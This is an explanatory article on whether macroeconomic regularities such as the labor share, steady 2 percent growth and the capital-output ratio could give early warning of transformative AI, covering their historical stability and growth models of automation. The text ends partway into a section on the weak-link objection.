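# Macroeconomic Regularities as Leading Indicators of Transformative AI

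## What are the macroeconomic regularities, and what would make them an early signal?

Macroeconomic regularities are ratios and growth rates that have stayed roughly constant for decades while most other things about the economy changed. In rich countries, workers receive about two thirds of income, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for over a century, and the stock of buildings, machines and software has grown about as fast as output. Economists built much of modern growth theory around these patterns. AI able to do most human work would probably end them, so some researchers now watch these figures for signs that such a change has begun. It is much less clear whether the figures would move early enough to serve as a warning.

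### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied it to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers only the AI's effects, not how it works or how closely its abilities resemble a person's. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a regularly updated set of US indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, requires the change to be at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and also to take vastly less time.

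Explosive growth means output growth about ten times the recent norm, which is 20 to 30 percent a year or more. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) sets the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output and cites a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to between 20 and 30 percent a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, but in under three years at 30 percent.

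Economists disagree widely about whether anything like this will happen. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, while others find annual world growth above 30 percent plausible. Explosive growth would be obvious in GDP data, but Acemoglu's figure comes to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

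The basic reason to look in national statistics is that GDP, wages and investment reflect what firms and households have done with AI, after the delays of adoption and across every industry the accounts cover, whereas a benchmark score measures what a system can do in a test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes one route to transformation in which a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Capital would then make up a growing share of production costs, and both interest rates and growth rates would rise greatly. The lab says the effects "should ultimately become visible" in its measures, but that may be too late for an early warning.

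### The Kaldor facts

The best-known list of regularities comes from the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, who published it in 1961 as a starting point for models of growth. In the short modern wording of Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Labor productivity grows at a sustained rate.
2. Capital per worker also grows at a sustained rate.
3. The return on capital is stable.
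4. The ratio of capital to output is stable.
5. Capital and labor receive stable shares of national income.
6. Growth rates differ appreciably among the fast-growing countries, by about 2 to 5 percent.

The sixth item concerns differences between countries and has little to do with detecting a break. Jones and Romer say the other five have moved from research papers to textbooks. Full automation would upset those five. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that machines able to replace workers throughout production would raise the growth rate dramatically and push labor's share of income toward zero.

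Kaldor called the facts "stylized" as a warning. *The Great Ratios in economics* (Smith, 2019) quotes him claiming the right to concentrate on broad tendencies and ignore detail, without vouching for the historical accuracy of the result. Robert Solow, whose growth model later absorbed the list, replied that the facts were certainly stylized but that one could question whether they were facts. Kaldor also meant them to describe long periods. Profits, wages and investment fluctuate within a business cycle, and the regularities appear only in averages over longer periods, whereas someone looking for an early signal must judge from a few recent quarters.

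The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek take the capital share to be about 33 percent today. The labor share stays steady when real wages grow as fast as productivity, and falls when they grow more slowly.

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. The investment ratio is spending on new capital divided by GDP. The short list above omits the investment ratio, but Kaldor included it in his own version of the fifth fact. He expected profit and wage shares to be steady where the investment ratio was steady, and saw a high correlation between that ratio and the profit share. Information capital is the part of the capital stock made up of computers, chips, data-center equipment and software.

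The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a ten-year bond pays 4.5 percent and lenders expect prices to rise by 2.5 percent a year, the real rate is about 2 percent. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real rate fairly directly. The real interest rate on safe bonds differs from the return on capital, although economists often treat the two as the same. Kaldor noted that the profit rate was substantially higher than the yield on government bonds.

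Simple arithmetic ties these quantities together. The return on capital equals the capital share divided by the capital-output ratio, so a capital share of one third and a capital stock worth three years of output give a return of about 11 percent before depreciation. There is a similar link for investment. To keep the capital-output ratio steady, an economy has to replace the capital that wears out and then expand the stock as fast as output grows:

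investment ratio = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital-output ratio

With growth of 3 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and a capital-output ratio of 3, the investment ratio is 24 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the formula gives 105 percent, which is more than the economy produces. Explosive growth and a capital-output ratio of 3 therefore cannot coexist for long, and at least one of Kaldor's constants must change, whatever the details of the technology. Because the formula links these aggregates, several of them moving at once may be only a single piece of evidence.

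### Growth accounting

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, after inflation. It can rise because technology improves, because workers become more skilled, or simply because each worker has more equipment. Growth accounting separates these causes, and what remains after the accounting is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, gives the relation for the United States:

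labor productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour + labor share × growth in labor composition

"Labor composition" is an adjustment for the age, education and sex of the workforce and for self-employment. Suppose labor composition stays constant, TFP grows by 1 percent, capital per hour grows by 3 percent and the capital share is one third. Capital then contributes one third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point, and labor productivity grows by 2 percent.

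The actual figures for 2025 are close to the example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labor productivity in US private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent. TFP contributed 0.8 points, capital per hour 0.9 and labor composition 0.4, which don't add up to exactly 2.2 because of rounding. In 2024 productivity grew by 3.0 percent. Most of the slowdown came from TFP, whose contribution fell from 1.5 points to 0.8.

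The split matters for interpreting AI's effects because labor productivity can grow without any TFP growth. If firms rushing to build data centers raised capital per hour by 6 percent while TFP stayed flat, labor productivity would grow by 2 percent, as in the first example, though no one had become better at turning inputs into output. The effect also depends on the capital share, which is the weight on capital per hour in the formula. If that share rose from one third to two thirds, the same increase in capital per hour would add twice as much to labor productivity, so a shift in income toward capital and faster productivity growth could reinforce each other.

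A jump in TFP is consistent with transformative AI but also with many other changes, because TFP is a residual that includes everything statisticians did not measure as an input. That covers new technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from one firm to another. The calculation also assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns the value of what it adds, and constant returns to scale, in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

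### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have long used aggregate data to warn of recessions. The Conference Board, the research organization that took over the official US indexes in the mid-1990s, sorts data series in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* by when they turn relative to the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders, housing permits and stock prices, tend to change direction before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with it. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, move afterward and are useful mainly for confirming that a turn was real.

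Whether an indicator is leading, coincident or lagging depends on the event. If transformative AI means growth of 20 percent or more, then GDP growth is a coincident indicator by definition and cannot give advance notice. If the event is the arrival of AI systems capable of most work, GDP growth would probably lag, because firms need time to deploy them. Real interest rates could lead in either case, since lenders and borrowers act on what they expect. But expectations can be wrong, and the Stanford lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators". Earlier indicators tend to be less reliable here, as they are in forecasting recessions.

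A useful early signal must move far enough ahead of the event for someone to act, be published promptly enough to preserve that lead, and seldom move for other reasons. The Conference Board applies six tests to its business-cycle series, including consistent timing, smoothness from month to month and prompt publication. When it applies them strictly, no quarterly series passes, because quarterly data come too late. This standard is a problem for the Kaldor aggregates, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labor productivity quarterly and TFP once a year.

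Aggregates can move for reasons other than AI, as they did during the pandemic. In 2020 US businesses shed less-skilled workers, which raised the average measured skill of those still employed. The labor composition measure rose by 2.8 percent that year, compared with an average of about 0.5 percent a year over 2019 to 2025. With a labor share of around 0.6, that change alone added about 1.7 percentage points to measured labor productivity growth. The measure fell by 0.8 percent in 2021 as the economy reopened.

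### How much a signal should change the odds

The third condition is the easiest to underrate, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that before looking at the data an observer puts the probability that a transformation is under way at 10 percent. Some aggregate then crosses a warning threshold. Suppose it would do so in 60 percent of the cases where a transformation is under way and in 20 percent of the cases where none is. The updated probability is:

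(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25 percent

Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases, a transformation is under way in 100, and the signal appears in 60 of those. It also appears in 180 of the other 900. So 180 of the 240 signals are false alarms, meaning readings that cross the threshold although no transformation is under way. Seeing the signal raises the probability of a transformation from 10 percent to 25 percent, but the most likely explanation is still something other than AI.

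Reducing false alarms improves the signal more than raising its sensitivity. If the aggregate crossed the threshold in every transformative case, the probability of a transformative case given the signal would rise only to 36 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20 percent to 5 percent, with sensitivity back at 60 percent, would raise it to 57 percent. If the original signal fails to appear, the probability drops from 10 percent to about 5.

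Research on financial crises has produced similar numbers. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, tested monthly indicators against 29 banking crises. The best indicator, the real exchange rate (a country's exchange rate adjusted for prices), signaled 52 percent of the crises, and its signals raised the probability of a crisis from about 10 percent to 24 percent. The gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates signaled every crisis for which there were data, but its signals raised the probability by less than 4 points, to 15.6 percent, because they also appeared so often when no crisis followed.

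Changing the threshold does not eliminate the problem. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart choose thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of many missed crises. The Conference Board's record shows how large this tradeoff can be. A popular rule treats three straight monthly declines in its index of leading indicators as a sign of recession, but the rule gave four clear false alarms between 1959 and 1999. Requiring four straight declines removes two of those false alarms, but declines of that length accompanied the start of only three of the six recessions in the period.

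The other obvious remedy is to combine indicators. In the worked example, the signal is three times as likely with a transformation as without one, so it triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. A second, equally strong signal would triple them again, to even odds, if it were independent of the first. But the Kaldor aggregates are far from independent. Productivity growth, the capital share and the investment ratio appear in the same identities, and a recession or an investment boom can shift all of them together.

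The 60 percent has to come from economic models, because researchers have dozens of past banking crises to study but no past cases of transformative AI. The nearest precedent, the Industrial Revolution, happened only once and long before anyone compiled national accounts. The 20 percent can at least draw on historical data about how often the aggregates have left their usual ranges without transformative AI.

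## How stable have they been?

An observer needs to know how the aggregates behaved before AI could have affected them to judge how often to expect a false alarm. Their stability up to 2022, when generative AI reached the general public, varies a good deal. US income per person has stayed close to a single trend line for about 150 years. The labor share was once famous for being constant, but it has moved much more than that reputation suggests, and the data behind the reputation were poor.

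### The constant wage share

The idea began with the British statistician Arthur Bowley, who concluded in 1937 that the share of earned income in total British income had not changed in any important way between 1880 and 1913, or between 1911 and 1924. Paul Samuelson's textbook later named this Bowley's Law. In 1939, John Maynard Keynes called the stability of labor's share "a bit of a miracle", citing two tables by the economist Michał Kalecki. They showed British manual workers receiving 40.7 to 43.7 percent of national income in every year listed from 1911 to 1935, and American manual workers receiving 34.9 to 39.3 percent from 1919 to 1934.

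Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories*, checked the sources of these tables and found them weak. The tables exclude salaries, which helps explain why the shares are so far below two thirds. A revision in the 1950s put the British wage bill for 1924 almost 12 percent above one of the estimates Kalecki used, and showed that Bowley's figure for 1938 was nearly 10 percent too low. Simon Kuznets allowed a margin of error of up to 20 percent for national income between the wars. Kalecki's British shares vary by only about 7 percent of their level, so errors of this size could have hidden a real movement or created a false one.

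Smith finds that Kaldor made only a couple of casual references to data when he put steady shares on his list in 1961. Klein and Kosobud (1961), in *Some Econometrics of Growth*, examined what they called the great ratios of economics, including savings to income, capital to output, capital to labor and labor's share. They fitted trend lines to US data for 1900 to 1953 and found significant trends in every ratio except labor's share and the participation rate. The capital-output ratio, which Kaldor had just called steady, had a trend.

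Their method had two problems. The sample includes two world wars, and each year's figure resembles the last, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. *A Reconsideration of the 'Great Ratios' of Economics* (1972) corrected for this resemblance and revised the original conclusions. The revised conclusions also held when the study added more recent data.

### Stable compared with what?

Robert Solow had already raised a more basic objection in 1958, in "A Skeptical Note on the Constancy of Relative Shares". Nobody believes that the labor share is literally constant, so a claim that it is relatively stable needs a comparison. Solow compared the aggregate with the labor shares of individual industries. The aggregate is a weighted average of these shares, and if they move independently, it will fluctuate less than they do. With 35 independent industries of equal size and variability,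 the aggregate would fluctuate only about a sixth as much as a single industry, because the fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the number of industries. If some force in the economy were holding the aggregate constant, the aggregate should fluctuate even less than that, since a rise in one industry's share would cause falls in others.

Garrido Ruiz explains in *Are Factor Shares Constant?* that Solow found the aggregate labor share fluctuated just as much as its components in US data for 1929 to 1954, and that Spanish data give the same result. *One of the things we know that ain't so* confirms this for 35 industries spanning the US economy from 1958 to 1996. Changes in the relative size of industries had almost nothing to do with movements in the aggregate share. Labor shares in different industries tended to move together, which amplified those movements.

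These results give no sign of a mechanism that pulls the labor share back to a fixed value, so its small movements in the decades after the Second World War were weak grounds for expecting it to remain stable. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that the labor share in US private business averaged 65.8 percent from 1948 to 2000 and had fallen to 61.3 percent by 2012. Jones had treated stable shares as a settled fact five years earlier, but now found the decline hard to interpret.

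Other rich countries departed from Bowley's Law sooner. According to Krämer, the labor share peaked in the mid-1970s in Austria and the Netherlands and in the early 1980s in Germany and France, then fell. It stayed closest to constant in the United States over the half century to 2009. The longest series, Bank of England data reproduced by Smith, shows the British wage share moving between roughly 55 and 75 percent from 1760 to 2016, with several lasting shifts in level. Smith says that whether this counts as stable is a matter of judgment, and Krämer likewise argues that no statistical test can set the threshold for stability.

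### Growth of 2 percent a year

Growth in income per person has been much closer to constant. US GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, and a straight line with a slope of 2 percent a year fits its logarithm closely. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) extends the series to 2022, and the line still fits. Jones (1995) found that a line fitted to the data from 1880 to 1929 would have predicted income per person in 1987 with an error of only about 5 percent.

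Until 2007, growth averaged over several years mostly stayed close to trend. It was 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.55 percent from 1995 to 2001 and 1.72 percent from 2001 to 2007. From 2007 to 2022, a period that began with a severe recession, growth averaged only about 1 percent a year.

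The Great Depression caused by far the largest departure from trend in the level of GDP per person, which fell by nearly 20 percent in four years. By 1939 it was passing its earlier peak, after growing by almost 4 percent a year for six years. That was about twice the historical norm, but the economy was only returning to its old path, so growth after a deep recession is a poor guide to the trend.

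Statisticians are less convinced by the straight line than Jones is. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, distinguished three possibilities: a single unbroken trend, shifts in the level of income that leave growth unchanged, and shifts in both. Their tests, on more than 139 years of data, did not favor constant steady-state growth. The Cleveland Fed's *Longer-Run Trends and the U.S. Economy* (2023), a speech from one of the US central bank's regional banks, also gives the 2 percent average but adds that long-run growth has been falling. Small differences in growth have large effects on living standards. According to the speech, growth of 2.25 percent a year for 20 years, instead of 1.75 percent, would raise income per person by an additional 13 percent or so of its current level. But these disputes concern differences of a percentage point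 or less, while explosive growth would be 20 percent or more.

Growth can stay steady while its causes change. Jones splits the 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s into 0.5 points from rising education and other human capital, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work and 1.3 from TFP. More than half of the TFP part came from devoting a growing share of the economy to research. Investment in software, research and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent. Most of these forces cannot continue indefinitely, since education levels off and research cannot absorb the whole workforce. Jones attributes only about 0.3 points to population growth, the one source in this account that could last.

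Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors each automated a good deal of work without raising growth above its 2 percent trend. Jones suggests that growth may have stayed on that trend only because a major invention arrived every few decades. If so, AI could be important even if growth stays at 2 percent, because growth would have slowed without it.

The trend is also recent. In Western Europe and the United States together, income per person grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006. By the blog Nintil's calculation, growth in the United States alone has averaged 1.76 percent a year since 1800 and 1.95 percent since 1870, which implies about 1.4 percent a year between 1800 and 1870. Jones and Romer include this acceleration in a revised list of six facts that growth theory should explain.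 The others are larger markets, the wider spread of growth rates among poorer countries, large international gaps in income and productivity, rising human capital, and the stability of skilled workers' pay relative to that of unskilled workers. Only the last is a constant of the kind Kaldor described. Trammell and Korinek call constant growth and a constant labor share "remarkably robust" across industrialized countries, but they also treat constant growth as an anomaly in the longer record. The growth rate rose around the Industrial Revolution and could rise again.

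### Waves in productivity

Labor productivity has been much less steady than income per person. The table gives Jones's figures for US private business, in percent a year. The two right-hand columns are contributions to growth in output per hour. Changes in workforce composition account for most of the rest.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Capital-output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
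| 1973–1990 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Jones counts the extra capital that firms install because of better technology as part of TFP growth, so these figures are about one and a half times as large as conventional ones. Multiplying them by a labor share of two thirds gives a conventional range of roughly 0.5 to 2.1 percent a year.

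Growth in output per hour halved after 1973, nearly doubled after 1995 and slowed again in the 2000s. Some economists date the last slowdown to 2003. On the conventional measure, TFP in private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. The slowdown was worse in manufacturing, where economists think output is easiest to measure. TFP growth there fell from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4 percent, which makes it hard to attribute the whole slowdown to free digital services that GDP doesn't count.

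Growth in income per person slowed much less after 1973 than growth in output per hour, falling by about 0.7 percentage points compared with 1.7. This is partly because a growing share of the population went out to work, and partly because the productivity figures leave out government.

All of the slowdown after 1973 came from TFP, and Jones says economists still haven't established its causes. Productivity growth can evidently shift by more than a percentage point for decades without anyone being able to explain why, even afterward. The increase after 1995 is more relevant to the risk of a false alarm, because transformative AI would also raise productivity growth.

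### Do the great ratios return to a fixed value?

Statisticians usually treat a constant ratio as a stationary one. A stationary series fluctuates around a fixed average and tends to return to it, whereas a nonstationary one can drift away permanently. According to Smith, a ratio may fail to be stationary because it has a steady trend, its average jumps to a new level, or it wanders without any tendency to return. The numerator may also persistently grow faster or slower than the denominator.

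Most tests have found little evidence that the great ratios are stable. A 2003 study of the G7 countries by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which Smith reviews, found almost no evidence that investment or consumption is stationary relative to output, and mixed evidence for the real interest rate. These tests are weak, however, because in fifty years of data a ratio that takes decades to return to its average looks much like one that never returns. Attfield and Temple found more support for stable investment and consumption ratios in Britain and the United States once they allowed for structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in a series' average or trend. Their result supports the theory but is less helpful for early warning, because an observer at the time would have to tell an ordinary break from the start of a transformation.

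Chudik, Pesaran and Smith (2023), in *Revisiting the Great Ratios Hypothesis*, pooled data from 17 countries over 1870 to 2016 to try to get around the weakness of single-country tests. Their method lets each country adjust at its own speed but estimates one long-run coefficient for all of them. If investment is a constant fraction of GDP in the long run, a 1 percent rise in GDP goes with a 1 percent rise in investment, and the coefficient is 1.

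The estimate for investment is 1.044, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.029 to 1.059. The interval excludes 1, so strictly the ratio is not constant, but the implied drift is slow. If GDP grew by 3 percent a year, an investment ratio of 20 percent would rise to about 23 percent after a century. The consumption ratio is harder to call constant. Its coefficient is 0.907, so if income per person grew by 2 percent a year, the ratio would fall from 70 percent to 58 percent over a century.

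Chudik and colleagues conclude that the data support five of the seven relations they tested. These are the relations for investment, consumption, imports relative to exports, public debt relative to GDP, and short-term relative to long-term interest rates. The other two involve inflation. The seven do not include the labor share or the capital-output ratio. The result for investment does not show that its ratio to output stayed within a narrow band from one decade to the next, because the method gives almost no weight to countries where investment and output showed no tendency to move back together after diverging, and it assumes that the ratio's normal level never shifts.

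The better evidence on the capital-output ratio is its size. US capital, public and private, has been worth about three years of output since 1929, or about two years excluding housing. The growth accounts above also imply real but slow changes in the ratio for private business. With a capital share of one third, the contributions in the last column imply that it fell by about 10 percent over the 25 years to 1973 and then rose by nearly 20 percent by 1990.

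The investment ratio is more volatile, and it depends on what counts as investment. Spending on equipment and structures was fairly stable as a share of US GDP for much of the period after 1929, then declined noticeably in the two decades before 2014, while spending on software and research rose. The price of equipment relative to other goods fell by more than two-thirds after 1960, yet equipment's share of spending held steady. In the US national accounts, which now count software and research as investment, gross private investment has stayed between roughly 13 and 21 percent of GDP since the late 1940s, with its low point in 2009.

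The real interest rate also once looked constant. Del Negro and colleagues, whose work Smith summarizes, studied seven advanced economies since 1870 and found that the world real rate was around 2 to 2.5 percent until about 1980, then began a long decline.

### Normal ranges

The ranges below are for the United States, except for the interest rate. The ranges for growth rates are of averages over the periods of five years or more given above, excluding the Depression and the recovery from it. Growth rates in single years vary far more.

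| Aggregate | Normal range before generative AI |
|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 1.7 to 2.6 percent a year until 2007, about 1 percent from 2007 to 2022 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.6 to 3.3 percent a year |
| TFP growth | About 0.5 to 2.1 percent a year |
| Capital-output ratio | About 3, drifting by 10 to 20 percent over decades |
| Investment ratio (private) | About 13 to 21 percent |
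| Labor share | About 61 to 66 percent |
| Real interest rate | 2 to 2.5 percent until about 1980, no settled range since |

Income per person is the aggregate in which a break from trend would mean the most. Outside the Depression, the rebound from it and the war boom that followed, its average growth stayed within about half a percentage point of 2 percent until 2007. The slowdown after 2007 was a larger deviation, but transformative AI would push growth up. The capital-output ratio is nearly as steady, but it compares a stock built up over decades with a single year's output, so a lasting change in it would normally take years to show.

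Productivity growth has varied enough in the past that the start of an acceleration could look like normal variation. A rise from 1.6 to 3 percent would nearly double the rate but only match the late 1990s, though a five-year average well above 3.3 percent would be new in the postwar record. Similarly, an investment boom would differ from earlier ones only if it pushed the investment ratio past 21 percent.

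The labor share and the real interest rate are the weakest indicators of the group. A labor share below 61 percent would be outside its past range, but that range already includes a fall of more than four points that began long before generative AI, so another fall of that size could easily be a continuation of the same trend. A real interest rate of 2.5 percent would be high compared with the 2010s but ordinary compared with the century before 1980.

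## Why would transformative AI break them?

Machines have been taking over human work since the Industrial Revolution without pushing these aggregates far from their usual ranges, so anyone who expects AI to push them further has to explain how AI would differ. The usual answer is that production with earlier machines still required people somewhere in the process. In standard growth models, this dependence on people keeps the aggregates steady, and they start to move when it disappears.

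### Labor as the bottleneck

Capital and labor have mostly been complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use the example of hammers: extra hammers are worth little without more hands to use them, but they make the existing hands more valuable. An economy that only accumulated capital would therefore eventually stop growing. Each new machine would add less output than the last, until all investment went into replacing worn-out machines.

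Sustained growth needs labor-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers. Trammell and Korinek put its growth in rich countries at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Inventors have a reason to favor it because firms can always build more capital, but the number of workers is more or less fixed, so it is profitable to get more out of each worker.

Suppose technology makes each worker 2 percent more productive every year and households save a constant fraction of their income. Output per worker, capital per worker and wages then all grow by 2 percent a year. Because capital grows as fast as output, the capital-output ratio, the return on capital, and the shares of income going to labor and capital stay constant. Most of Kaldor's list therefore follows from a single assumption about technology, and most of it would fail together if that assumption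 failed.

### How the capital share responds

The size of the response depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms replace labor with capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. The constant-elasticity production function assumes that this number never changes:

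Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, σ is the elasticity and a is a fixed weight. A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labor is, so AK is effective capital and BL is effective labor. In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output. For capital, that is the derivative of Y with respect to K. Multiplying it by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share, a(AK/Y)^ρ. The same steps give the labor share, (1 − a)(BL/Y)^ρ. Dividing one by the other removes Y:

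capital share / labor share = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/BL)^ρ

If the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, and growth in effective capital relative to labor raises the capital share. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, and the same growth lowers the capital share. If it is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the shares stay constant.

If capital's share of income starts at one third, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.5. If effective capital per worker then grows by 10 percent a year for ten years while B stays the same, AK/BL rises by a factor of 2.59. With an elasticity of 1.25, ρ is 0.2, so the ratio of the shares rises by a factor of 2.59^0.2, or 1.21, to 0.605, which means a capital share of about 38 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25, so the ratio falls to 0.39 and the capital share to about 28 percent.

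The figures of 1.25 and 10 percent come from a simulation by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded from tests on actual data that explosive growth was not near. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the capital share in the simulation rises slowly and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Such slow movement would make a poor early warning, because a rise of four or five points in a decade is about as large as the fall in the US labor share before generative AI. At that pace, the capital share would take about 36 years to reach half of income. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers (ρ = 1), it would reach 56 percent within the first ten years.

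In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers the labor share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, wages rise while the labor share falls, so healthy wage growth would not rule out a transformation.

### When machines can do the work

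For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. In their simplest case machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 1, the economy invests 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Once labor's contribution is small, capital and output both grow by about 25 percent a year. This growth requires no further inventions, because a shortage of workers no longer limits what additional capital can produce. The labor share, BL/(AK + BL), shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates. If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

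If the elasticity is above 1 but substitution is imperfect, the labor share still falls toward zero. Wages rise quickly, though, because abundant capital continues to make workers somewhat more productive.

Natural resources could slow all this down, but they account for less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise in that share. If capital earned the other 95 percent, growth would settle at the rate of technological progress divided by one minus the capital share. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth would be 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when the capital share is one third.

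Full automation could also arrive without a sudden advance in AI. In another of their models, robots that can do all work are possible from the start but cost too much. As capital accumulates, wages rise, until a robot becomes cheaper than a worker. Factor shares are constant up to that point and the labor share falls after it, so an observer would see no earlier drift from which to predict the break.

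Automating research alone works differently, since production would still need workers. The effect depends on how strongly technology responds to research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimated elasticity of one third, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter. When capital does the research, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. But each round adds only a third as much as the one before, so the total is one and a half times the original effect, and long-run growth rises by half instead of exploding.

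Growth would explode if the estimate were above 1. Estimates for individual fields are above 1 for software and about 5 for semiconductors, though both leave out any help from progress in other fields. Even with weak feedback, growth could be rapid for a while. If AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

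Automating research would probably leave the labor share well above zero, because people would still have to produce goods. TFP and output could accelerate while the labor share looked normal.

Automating production as well makes explosive growth much easier to reach. Suppose machines do all research, the payoff to research is still one third, and production is Cobb-Douglas. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition for this case, growth explodes once the capital share in production passes two thirds, about twice its present level. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in production is above 1, growth explodes no matter how weak the payoff to research is, at least until natural resources become a serious constraint.

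### What the elasticity has been

Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Havranek, Gechert and colleagues) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. It attributes this high average to publication bias, comparisons across countries, and the omission of the condition that describes how firms choose capital. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3. The other recent estimates cited in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) range from 0.4 to 0.7.

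Computers fit this pattern. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US private business income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Prices fell faster than quantities rose, as expected with an elasticity below 1.

The economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view, that capital has long been a good substitute for labor. Trammell and Patel reply that, if this were true, growth would have accelerated with each advance in technology. They also point out that advanced countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, which would not be the case if capital were a good substitute for labor.

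But an elasticity of 0.3 would cut the capital share in the ten-year example above from one third to about 5 percent. Nothing like that has happened, even though machines have improved greatly, because firms kept giving them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines went on improving, the capital share in US private business would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 percent.

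Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may not hold for AI, because the elasticity depends on whether firms can move tasks between people and machines. It is low when the division of tasks is fixed and higher when firms can change it. AI that could do every task would make capital and labor perfect substitutes, whatever the elasticity had been before. The historical estimates are good evidence about an economy in which no machine could do every task.

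There are small signs to watch for. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had since appeared. If the value of computing stopped falling as its quantity grew, its share of income would begin to rise. Trammell also noted that capital receives only about half the value of US computer and electronic products when labor throughout the supply chain is counted. A product for which capital's share approached 100 percent would be new.

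### The weak-link objection

The main argument against a rapid break is that output depends on the tasks machines still cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies an older idea from the economist William Baumol, that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The paper was partly trying to explain why growth and the capital share were both fairly stable for most of the 20th century, when an influential model by Joseph Zeira implies that automation should raise both.

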